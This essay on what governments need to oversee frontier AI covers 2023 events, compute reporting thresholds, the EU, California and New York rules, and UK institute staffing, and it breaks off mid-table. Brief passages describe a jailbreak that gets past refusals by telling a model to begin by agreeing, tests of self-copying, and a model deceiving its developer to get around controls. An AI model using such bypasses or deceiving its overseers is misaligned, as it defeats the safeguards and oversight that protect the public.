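# What governments needed in 2023 to oversee frontier AI

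## The problem governments faced in 2023

In 2023 governments began to ask what they would need to oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, built these models and decided when to release them. Ministers hoped the models would speed up medical diagnosis and raise productivity, but feared they could also help someone design a weapon or break into a computer network. To judge either prospect, governments needed information about the models, staff who could interpret it, money and equipment for testing, and legal power to act on the results, but most had little of any of these.

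The need for oversight became pressing when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom tenth. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing used to train it, the makeup of its training data and the training method, citing competition and safety.

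### Definitions

GPT-4 is a foundation model, meaning that it was trained on a very broad range of data and that people can adapt it to many tasks. In most of its training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model slightly. This process repeats across an enormous quantity of writing.

Two definitions of frontier AI circulated in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined it as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (October 2023) included any highly capable general-purpose model that matched or exceeded the most advanced models of the day, without making danger part of the definition.

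The British wording covers even a harmless model if it leads the field, and the threshold moves each time a company releases something better. The other wording requires someone to judge a model's danger before anyone has tested it. Anderljung and colleagues dealt with this by including models that could have dangerous abilities, and they suggested identifying these at first by the very large amount of computing used to train them. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise to write into regulation.

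An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In the simplest kind, testers put the same questions to several models and compare the answers. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make the model fail or cause harm. President Joe Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described red-teaming as a structured effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, treats red-teaming as one of several evaluation techniques.

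### Who knew what

OpenAI's reticence was common among leading developers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten of them on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclosed, such as whether a company gave the size of its model. The average score was 37, and the highest was Meta's 54. Companies averaged 62% on questions about what their models could do, but only 24% on risks and 17% on computing resources. None published an outside assessment of whether its safeguards worked. The scores reflect only public information, so companies might have told governments more in private, but few governments had any regular channel for asking in 2023.

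Transparency had not improved much two years later. Wan (2025) reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies. Still, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes a similar decline at OpenAI alone, which published a long research paper on GPT-3 but scattered its information on GPT-5 across launch posts, model pages and safety documents.

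The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described a "large information asymmetry" between developers and those who oversee them. Disclosure can narrow that gap, but even a government that obtained every document in OpenAI's files would not have learned what OpenAI itself did not know. The UK government's discussion paper explained that developers could observe how a model behaved but had little understanding of why. A frontier model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers that no engineer wrote and that do not correspond neatly to human concepts.

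### Three problems

A July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues based its case for regulation on three features of frontier models. Several of its 24 contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the proposal to regulate the industry came partly from inside it.

**Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.** In the paper's example, after companies had released their models, users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at hard problems. The models already had this ability, but the developers' tests had missed it.

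Developers could predict some things very well. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to forecast its final error at predicting text, where C is the computing used in training, L is the error, and c is the part of the error that more computing cannot remove. The forecast was accurate, though it was based on small models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. But average error is a poor guide to any particular skill. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Researchers dispute whether abilities emerge as suddenly as some charts suggest, but regulators need not settle that dispute, because either way nobody in 2023 could reliably list in advance which new skills the next model would have.

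**Misuse of released models is hard to prevent.** Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals, known as jailbreaks. According to the UK discussion paper, a user could often get around a refusal just by telling the model to start its reply by agreeing. A more basic problem is that the same ability can be used for good or harm. A model that writes persuasive advertising can also write persuasive propaganda, and the developer usually cannot tell which one a customer wants.

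**Models spread quickly.** In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Within about a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. In March, Stanford researchers trained LLaMA further on answers from an OpenAI model and produced an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a copy cost very little, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their cases of rapid spread were not necessarily typical, and some were harmless or useful. In one case, OpenFold, other scientists took about two years to reproduce DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

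These problems compound one another. If a company releases the weights of a model and someone later discovers a dangerous ability in it, no one can recall the copies. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues doubted that governments could rely on regulating AI only where people use it, such as in hospitals or power stations. Criminals would not submit their use of a model to the regulators of those sectors. But releasing weights also helped oversight. It did more than any other practice to let outsiders examine a model, and companies that did it averaged 53% on the transparency index's questions about data, labour and computing, compared with 9% for closed companies.

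### The events of 2023

Governments responded within months, mostly with money, promises and new bodies. The main steps in Britain and the United States were these:

- **24 April:** The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers presented it mainly as a way to spread the use of AI and build national capability.
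- **16 May:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable models.
- **18 June:** Britain named the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. By this point, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research had become a key focus, and AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models.
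- **21 July:** Leading AI companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing, security and sharing information.
- **30 October:** Biden signed the executive order, which required developers to report on the largest training runs and set out to increase the government's own capacity to regulate AI. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as Werner (2023) noted in a later update to *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Executive Order*.
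- **1–2 November:** Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where some governments and companies also agreed on a plan for testing new models before release.

The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Of the steps in the list, only the executive order put a legal duty on developers, and a later president could cancel it by signing another order.

### What Bletchley concluded

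Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration, as did the European Union. The text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories gave developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies that would include evaluation metrics, testing tools and "relevant public sector capability". They accepted no binding obligation, and the only deadline they set was to meet again in 2024.

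Roundtable 6, on national policymakers, discussed what a single government should do. Its chair was Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. Her summary appears in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection from all eight roundtables. The participants wanted regulation to be proportionate to risk and to go together with innovation, for instance through product safety laws and sandboxes (arrangements in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision). They thought governments needed to better understand frontier abilities and how people apply AI in different fields. They also wanted governments to build capacity, possibly with shared resources and common standards, and to move fast while investing in education and skills to maintain public trust.

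The roundtable's published conclusions are uncontroversial but give governments little to act on. Its brief listed monitoring, accountability mechanisms, licensing and approaches to open-source models, but the conclusions take no position on the last two. They specify no budget, threshold or legal power, and on the new safety institutes they record only that governments should think further about what work these would take on. Finlay's own account, in the Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, is similar in tone, reporting that participants recognised they should resist "binary choices between regulation and innovation".

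Participants in other summit sessions raised bolder ideas. Roundtable 3, on loss of control, discussed greater restrictions on some frontier development, or potentially even a pause. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that models might have to pass "gates" before release and be presumed dangerous until proven safe. Several participants also expected that governments would eventually have to turn voluntary commitments into law. These remained suggestions for later meetings. The governments had very different legal systems, and most had taken up the subject that year, so their discussion was perhaps never likely to yield more than general principles.

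A more basic obstacle was that the participants disagreed about which risks came first. Roundtable 3, which had in mind machines that escape human control, concluded that current models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule one out for future models. Roundtable 4, on AI in society, had in mind elections and unequal access to health care. It concluded that known frontier AI already posed an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

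Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, described three camps in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Some participants feared human extinction. Others, notably Meta, saw mostly benefits. Martin placed himself in between, with those who see a series of separate, manageable problems, from disinformation to cyberattacks. He argued that governments can only put effort into so many problems. A decade or two earlier, he wrote, they had prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came and had neglected the ordinary software flaws behind daily theft and disruption.

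The official answer, in the chair's summary, was that governments could work on both frontier risks and existing harms. That is true of policy in general but less true when a small team is deciding whom to hire. A government that puts biological weapons first needs biologists, security clearances and access to models before release, while one that puts discrimination first needs investigators in the agencies that already police employers and lenders. Martin's comparison also has a weakness, since a false alarm about one technology is poor evidence about another. He granted that even the most determined optimist would accept some monitoring of extreme risks. That is a fair amount of common ground, because monitoring alone requires information and people who understand it.

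### Capacity as a chain

To address any of these risks, a government needs several capacities that depend on one another. Officials need information to know that a model exists and what its developer knows about it. They need staff who can use that information to ask the right questions, and testing to answer them. Someone then has to decide whether the model may be released, and that decision has little effect unless it is legally binding.

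A hypothetical developer finishes training a model in March and plans to release its weights in May. Under ordinary questioning, the model provides no more information about dangerous pathogens than a textbook, but when connected to a few specialist programs, it can spot and correct the mistakes that usually defeat a beginner. The developer tested it only under ordinary questioning and believes it is safe. If the government has every part of the chain in place, officials hear about the model in March, a biologist on the staff asks what it can do with tools, testers find out in April, and an official with the authority to do so holds back the release.

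If nobody has to tell the government about new models, officials learn of this one on launch day in May, and thousands of people have copies by the time officials have tested it. If the developer reports promptly but the ministry has no specialist, the company's test results look reassuring and no one thinks to ask whether the testers connected any tools. The outcome may be even worse if the ministry has good staff but poor access. The team gets three days to test a version that refuses sensitive questions, they find nothing, and the minister cites the clean result in parliament.

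The last case is a government that does everything else well but has no legal power. Its testers find the problem in April and tell the company. The company doubts the result and has a rival about to launch, so it releases the model on schedule. Officials can warn the public, but potential attackers would then also learn which model to download.

Cooperation from developers can make up for a missing law, and employees who speak out can make up for a missing reporting rule. In 2023 governments relied heavily on developers, who had promised access to their models but could withdraw it. Legal power alone would not have helped much either. A minister who could block any model but had no one to examine it would have to guess whether it was dangerous, and might block a harmless product or allow a dangerous one.

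## How a government finds out what developers are building

In the example of a model that finishes training in March and reaches the public in May, officials could act in time only because they heard about the model in March. Policy researchers use the term "visibility" for a government's knowledge of who is building which models and what abilities and safeguards those models have.

Officials can learn some of what developers are building from public sources. The rest has to come from developers, who may share it voluntarily or because a law requires it, from employees who raise concerns, from companies that rent out computing power, or from government inspections. These sources become available at different points in a model's life, and most depend on people or companies that may have reasons to withhold information.

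### What officials can measure for themselves

Two years before the Bletchley summit, Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should measure AI progress continuously and largely on their own. They pointed out that governments use regular inflation figures to manage the economy but learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. Yet the field produced plenty of public data, including research papers, test scores and products that anyone could buy.

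Facial recognition shows how this might work. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems from five companies and found that they worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM updated its system in response. The following year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested more than a hundred systems and published 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to make such audits continuous rather than occasional. They expected officials to have only the access an ordinary customer has.

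For systems still in development, they suggested monitoring inputs such as computing power. More computing tends to make a language model more capable, in both useful and harmful ways, so officials who know where companies are using large amounts of it can anticipate where powerful models will appear. In 2021 officials could often estimate these amounts from published papers. By 2023 that was much harder, since OpenAI had withheld the figure for GPT-4. Public measurement also cannot cover models that a company is still training or uses only internally.

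The proposal is still useful for tracking released models, and a government that adopted it would gain staff who understand the technology. Whittlestone and Clark warned that a government might set up a measurement body that produces figures no policymaker needs, so they recommended small pilot projects, each tied to a specific policy question. They also predicted that companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests if governments did nothing. By July 2023 the subject was being debated in Britain, where the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) examined how government could monitor foundation models and which gaps in existing monitoring it was well placed to fill.

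### Voluntary disclosure

The simplest way for a government to learn more than the public knows is to ask developers. In 2023 this was the main channel in both Britain and the United States. It needs no legislation, and a cooperative developer can explain things that officials would not have thought to ask about.

When reporting is voluntary, the developer decides what to share and when, and usually shares most at release, when officials have the least time to respond. A company that reports a worrying test result may look worse than a rival that ran no test, so both have a reason to say less. California's legislature cited uneven reporting when it passed a disclosure law, SB 53, in 2025. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature accepted that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but found that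 not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

The US federal government has nonetheless returned to a voluntary approach. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gives officials limited early access to some advanced models and explicitly rules out licensing. An earlier outline gave officials 90 days to assess a model, longer than the final version allows. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interpreted the order as an attempt to see what developers are building without a formal approval process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes it as an expansion of voluntary oversight for national security.

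### Executive Order 14110's reporting rule

The main attempt in 2023 to make disclosure compulsory was section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110. A president needs statutory authority to demand this, so Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, drew attention to this use of a Cold War law to regulate AI testing.

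The Commerce Department later explained its reasoning in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that the government had to know whether the most capable models were available, reliable and secure against attack, because manufacturers of aircraft, satellites and security software were already using AI. The argument is reasonable for those purposes, but it would be harder to apply to other concerns about AI, such as discrimination in hiring.

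The order, in the text that the Federal Register carries, applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous uses. Companies that were developing such models, or intended to, had to report:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from interference;
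- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them from theft;
- the results of red-teaming, including any tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

Until Commerce wrote a more detailed definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model of this kind could be dangerous.

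Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024) explains that under the existing regulations, companies didn't have to report anything until they received such a survey. The rule proposed in September would have required them to report every quarter without waiting for a survey. Each company would have told Commerce about any training run above the reporting threshold that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Officials estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

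If the model in the March example had been large enough, its developer would have had to mention the training run in the notice due on 15 October, which covered plans up to the following April. Commerce would have known about the model about seven months before its release, but officials would still have depended on the company's account. The order required developers to hand over their red-teaming results, but not to connect the model to specialist tools before testing it. Commerce might therefore have received the same falsely reassuring results.

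The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when Trump's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Biden's order and 77 other orders and actions. Developers no longer had a standing federal duty to report what they were training. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use the same statute again.

### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

A developer can estimate the computing it needs before training begins. The usual approximation is:

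training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only those.

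Two examples show where the legal lines fall:

- A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. This is below both the American line and the European Union's line of 10^25.
- A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is nearly four times the European line but less than half of the American one.

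The developer of the larger model would have to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The American threshold was therefore high for its time. When Commerce proposed its rule, it noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

The measured size of a training run also depends on how the developer counts operations. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one step, and Commerce's proposal specified that this step counts as two operations. If a developer counted it as one, a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would appear half as large and fall below the reporting threshold.

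For computing clusters, the order set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. At a more realistic 40% of the maximum, it would take about a month. A developer could train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report by running it for longer, which is one reason to have both thresholds. The order counted only machines in a single data centre. Commerce's proposal dropped that condition, so a developer could not have avoided reporting a cluster by spreading it across several buildings.

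### Does computing measure danger?

Critics object that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do, and is becoming a worse one.

A fixed computing threshold would cover fewer and fewer of the models it was meant for, partly because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Suppose that improvements halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, so a developer could then build a model with that ability and stay well below the American threshold.

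Developers also improve models after the main training run, through further training on selected examples or with rewards for good answers. A law that counted only the main run would miss this, so SB 53 adds the computing used in later training to the total.

The computing a model uses while answering is harder to account for. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 1.4 × 10^15 operations. That is a hundred times what it would use for a 100-token reply, and may produce a much better answer, but it is tiny compared with the computing used in training. None of it counts towards the threshold, and neither does any ability a model gains when a user connects it to outside tools.

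Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, causes a similar difficulty. The Stanford researchers used it to make their imitation of ChatGPT. Such copies are often worse than the original, but they can inherit some of its abilities at a small fraction of the cost. SB 53's definition counts the computing that went into a model and its predecessors, but has no clear provision for the computing that went into a separate model that supplied the answers.

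Supporters of thresholds can accept all of this and reply that computing is only a first filter. Officials would use it to pick out the few models they should ask about, then judge from the answers and from tests whether a model is dangerous. Computing has some practical strengths as a filter. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The number is also fairly simple to calculate, and outsiders can check it against records of chips and electricity. California's criteria for reviewing its definitions are similar: developers should be able to tell early whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and other parties should be able to verify the result.

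A threshold used as a filter works well for harmless models above it, since officials can look at them and move on, but officials may never look at dangerous models below it. Thresholds therefore need regular updating, and governments need another way to catch models that the filter misses. Biden's order directed Commerce to revise its technical conditions regularly, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. California's legislature also found that smaller developers might one day build models that pose catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need another law.

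### Records from computing providers

Many developers rent their computing from cloud companies, which know who their customers are and how many chips each one uses. Section 4.2 of Biden's order sought to use this information by telling Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce decided otherwise, that meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the size threshold. The report would include the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

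Such a report is of little use if the customer gave a false name. The order therefore called for identity checks like those banks run on people opening accounts. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to log in. The legal basis differed from that of the rule for developers. Biden relied on emergency economic powers and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015.

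This channel's main attraction is that officials do not have to rely on the developer. If a cloud company reports a very large training run and no developer does, officials know whom to ask about it. But a cloud company cannot easily tell what its customer is computing, and a customer could divide the work among several providers so that none sees a large run. Developers that own their data centres have no outside provider to report them, and a foreign customer can go to a cloud company outside American jurisdiction. The order's reports also covered only foreign customers, so they would have revealed nothing about an American developer. The instruction to Commerce ended with the rest of the order in January 2025.

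### Inspectors and employees

A company chooses what to write in its reports, but an inspector can ask to see the original test logs or check whether the security measures described in a report exist. The Defense Production Act allows inspection of "books, records, and other writings, premises or property", but Commerce's proposed rule relied on written questions. Inspection is expensive and requires someone who knows what a careful test looks like, and a company can prepare for a visit.

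Employees already know what to look for, and they may know of problems that their company has left out of its report, such as a model behaving strangely in testing. But employees who speak up risk their careers, and they may have signed agreements that forbid them to discuss their work. Whistleblower laws reduce these risks by prohibiting retaliation and specifying where employees can take their concerns.

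According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, an expert group convened by California's governor recommended whistleblower protection in June 2025, along with transparency and incident reporting. SB 53 followed these recommendations, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists extended whistleblower protection among the law's main provisions. The special protection applies only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. This includes the people most likely to notice a problem but leaves out many others who might come across one.

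Employees' reports to California's attorney general are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymous summary of them each year. Even when whistleblowers are well protected, a government cannot control when they report, and a lack of reports may mean either that nothing is wrong or that nobody dared to come forward.

### The duties in December 2026

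Two compulsory regimes for frontier developers, in the EU and California, are now in force, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024). These duties have applied since August 2025.

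California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as a transparency-first approach, which gives the state evidence for later regulation.

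SB 53 provides less early warning than Biden's reporting rule would have. It does not require developers to announce a training run, so in the March example the state might not learn of the model until its release in May. The law partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, although a developer may propose another reasonable schedule.

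New York's RAISE Act has changed several times. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it was too vague, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version still differs from California's in places and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The starting date had not changed when Public.Law last checked the text on its page *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* on 24 October 2026.

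The new office will know which companies it oversees. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay fees that fund the office, and that the office may consider further reporting requirements. A company that does not file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, published by Public.Law. That is a trivial sum for a company with revenue in the hundreds of millions, but the office will also publish a list of the companies that have filed.

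| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Duties apply since August 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Computing line | 10^26 (10^23 for biological models) | 10^25 | 10^26 | Key definitions follow California's |
| First notice of a model | Before training, under the proposed rule | Within two weeks of crossing the line or expecting to | At release, apart from internal-use summaries | Internal-use summaries; public documents |
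| Deadline for incidents | None | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |

Officials learn from incident reports about problems that appear after a model is in use, including ones that no test predicted. In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports. In New York, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, according to the text on the State Senate's website.

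The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Under SB 53, stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the fourth category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer whose most advanced model is stolen could therefore have no duty under this provision to tell the state until someone is hurt. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from reports of near misses, but SB 53 will produce few such reports.

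### Keeping developers' secrets

A government that collects this information becomes a target itself. Under Biden's order, Commerce would have held the locations of the largest computing clusters, descriptions of how companies guarded their weights, and test results on biological weapons. A foreign intelligence service could use such files to plan a theft, and would no longer need to break into each company separately. Commerce proposed that companies email their quarterly notices, but in the same document it called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

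The laws protect this information mainly by limiting who can see it. The Defense Production Act restricts the publication of what companies submit. California must restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and it exempts incident reports from public records requests. New York limits access in a similar way. In both states, developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish if they describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

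These rules do not protect against a skilled hacker or a careless official, so it is safer for a government not to hold the most damaging details. For example, officials rarely need a full description of a company's defences if an inspector can examine them on site and record only whether they are adequate. Officials can also delete old reports. These measures reduce what a thief could steal, but the inspections require inspectors whom both the government and the company trust.

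Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to judge whether officials responded well to a warning. California's yearly summaries of incidents and employee reports, which begin in 2027, are a compromise. But with so few frontier developers, even an anonymous summary may reveal which company it describes, so the state may have to leave out the details that would make it useful.

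## Building a technical team inside government: staff, money and independence

A government that receives a developer's test results needs staff who can tell whether the tests were any good. Very few civil servants could do this in 2023. That November, Britain and the United States each set up an institute to employ people who could. The British institute has since grown to more than 100 technical staff. The American one has been renamed twice, has a small budget and has spent much of 2026 without a permanent director.

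### How Britain began

In June 2023 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join in April. Ian Hogarth gave these figures in September in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), formerly the Foundation Model Taskforce, which he chaired. He also quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had said of AI in May that "there's no one in the government who could get it right".

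Besides its £100 million, the taskforce had unusually direct access to senior ministers. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the department's secretary of state. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office, where he had a reputation for recruiting good teams. Otherwise, the taskforce followed the ordinary rules. The department's most senior civil servant was responsible for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and ministers answered to Parliament.

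Hogarth recruited an advisory board for the team. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended; the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; and a practising doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. AI researchers understood how models fail and intelligence officials understood what hostile groups were attempting, but in 2023 few people knew much about both.

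The taskforce borrowed people too. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, joined temporarily on secondment. Other partners supplied skills the government lacked, including ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. These arrangements let the taskforce begin work before it had finished hiring.

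The Frontier AI Taskforce's recruits included researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety nonprofits. After 11 weeks, the taskforce reported that its team had more than 50 years of collective experience in frontier AI. On 30 October, Hogarth (2023) reported 150 years of collective experience and 11 partner organisations in his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*.

Days later the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (now UK AISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave several reasons for creating it. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality. Only a government could test for some national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Ministers also needed to understand the technology better to make good policy on it.

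By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team. The institute also planned an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit from the many AI researchers already working there.

Temporary contracts probably contributed to this speed. In a 2024 advert, the AI Safety Institute offered between £105,000 and £135,000 for a post of 12 to 24 months, open to people on loan or secondment. The contract was labelled "not fair and open", the civil service term for an appointment made without the open competition that the law normally requires. The rules allow this for some short-term posts. A manager can fill such a post quickly, but outsiders have less assurance that the best candidate got it, and the recruit may leave soon after learning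 how government works.

### What "years of experience" measures

The taskforce got its figure by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI, so ten researchers with five years each would count as 50 years. Rajkumar had three years, so by this measure the government's expertise grew about seventeenfold in 11 weeks. Hogarth more cautiously described the increase as an order of magnitude.

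The figure had some value in 2023 because it showed that people with real experience of the technology had agreed to work for the government, which Schmidt and others had doubted would happen. It was also a better measure than a count of everyone with "AI" in their job title.

But very different teams can have the same total years of experience. Six people with 25 years each have 150 years between them, and so do 50 people with three years each. The larger team could test several models at once, while the smaller one might have better judgement about which tests matter. The total also leaves out how many hours each person works for the government, which matters when a research director keeps a university post. Since the taskforce did not define "frontier", readers could not tell whether a decade of research on older kinds of AI counted.

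Government testing also requires skills other than experience with AI. In the example of the model that could correct a beginner's mistakes with pathogens, the crucial employee was a biologist, who might have no frontier AI experience. The sum also excludes the officials who turn test results into advice a minister can use. By May 2024 Hogarth was reporting the number of researchers instead. That is easier to check, but like the sum, it gives little information about how long people stay or whether their work changes any decision.

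### Staff, pay and money in 2026

UK AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the total lower in May, at roughly 100 employees.

The institute pays its researchers more than ordinary civil servants by adding a "technical allowance" to a conventional base salary. An advert that closed in June 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, set out the full scale:

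| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 | £65,000–£75,000 |
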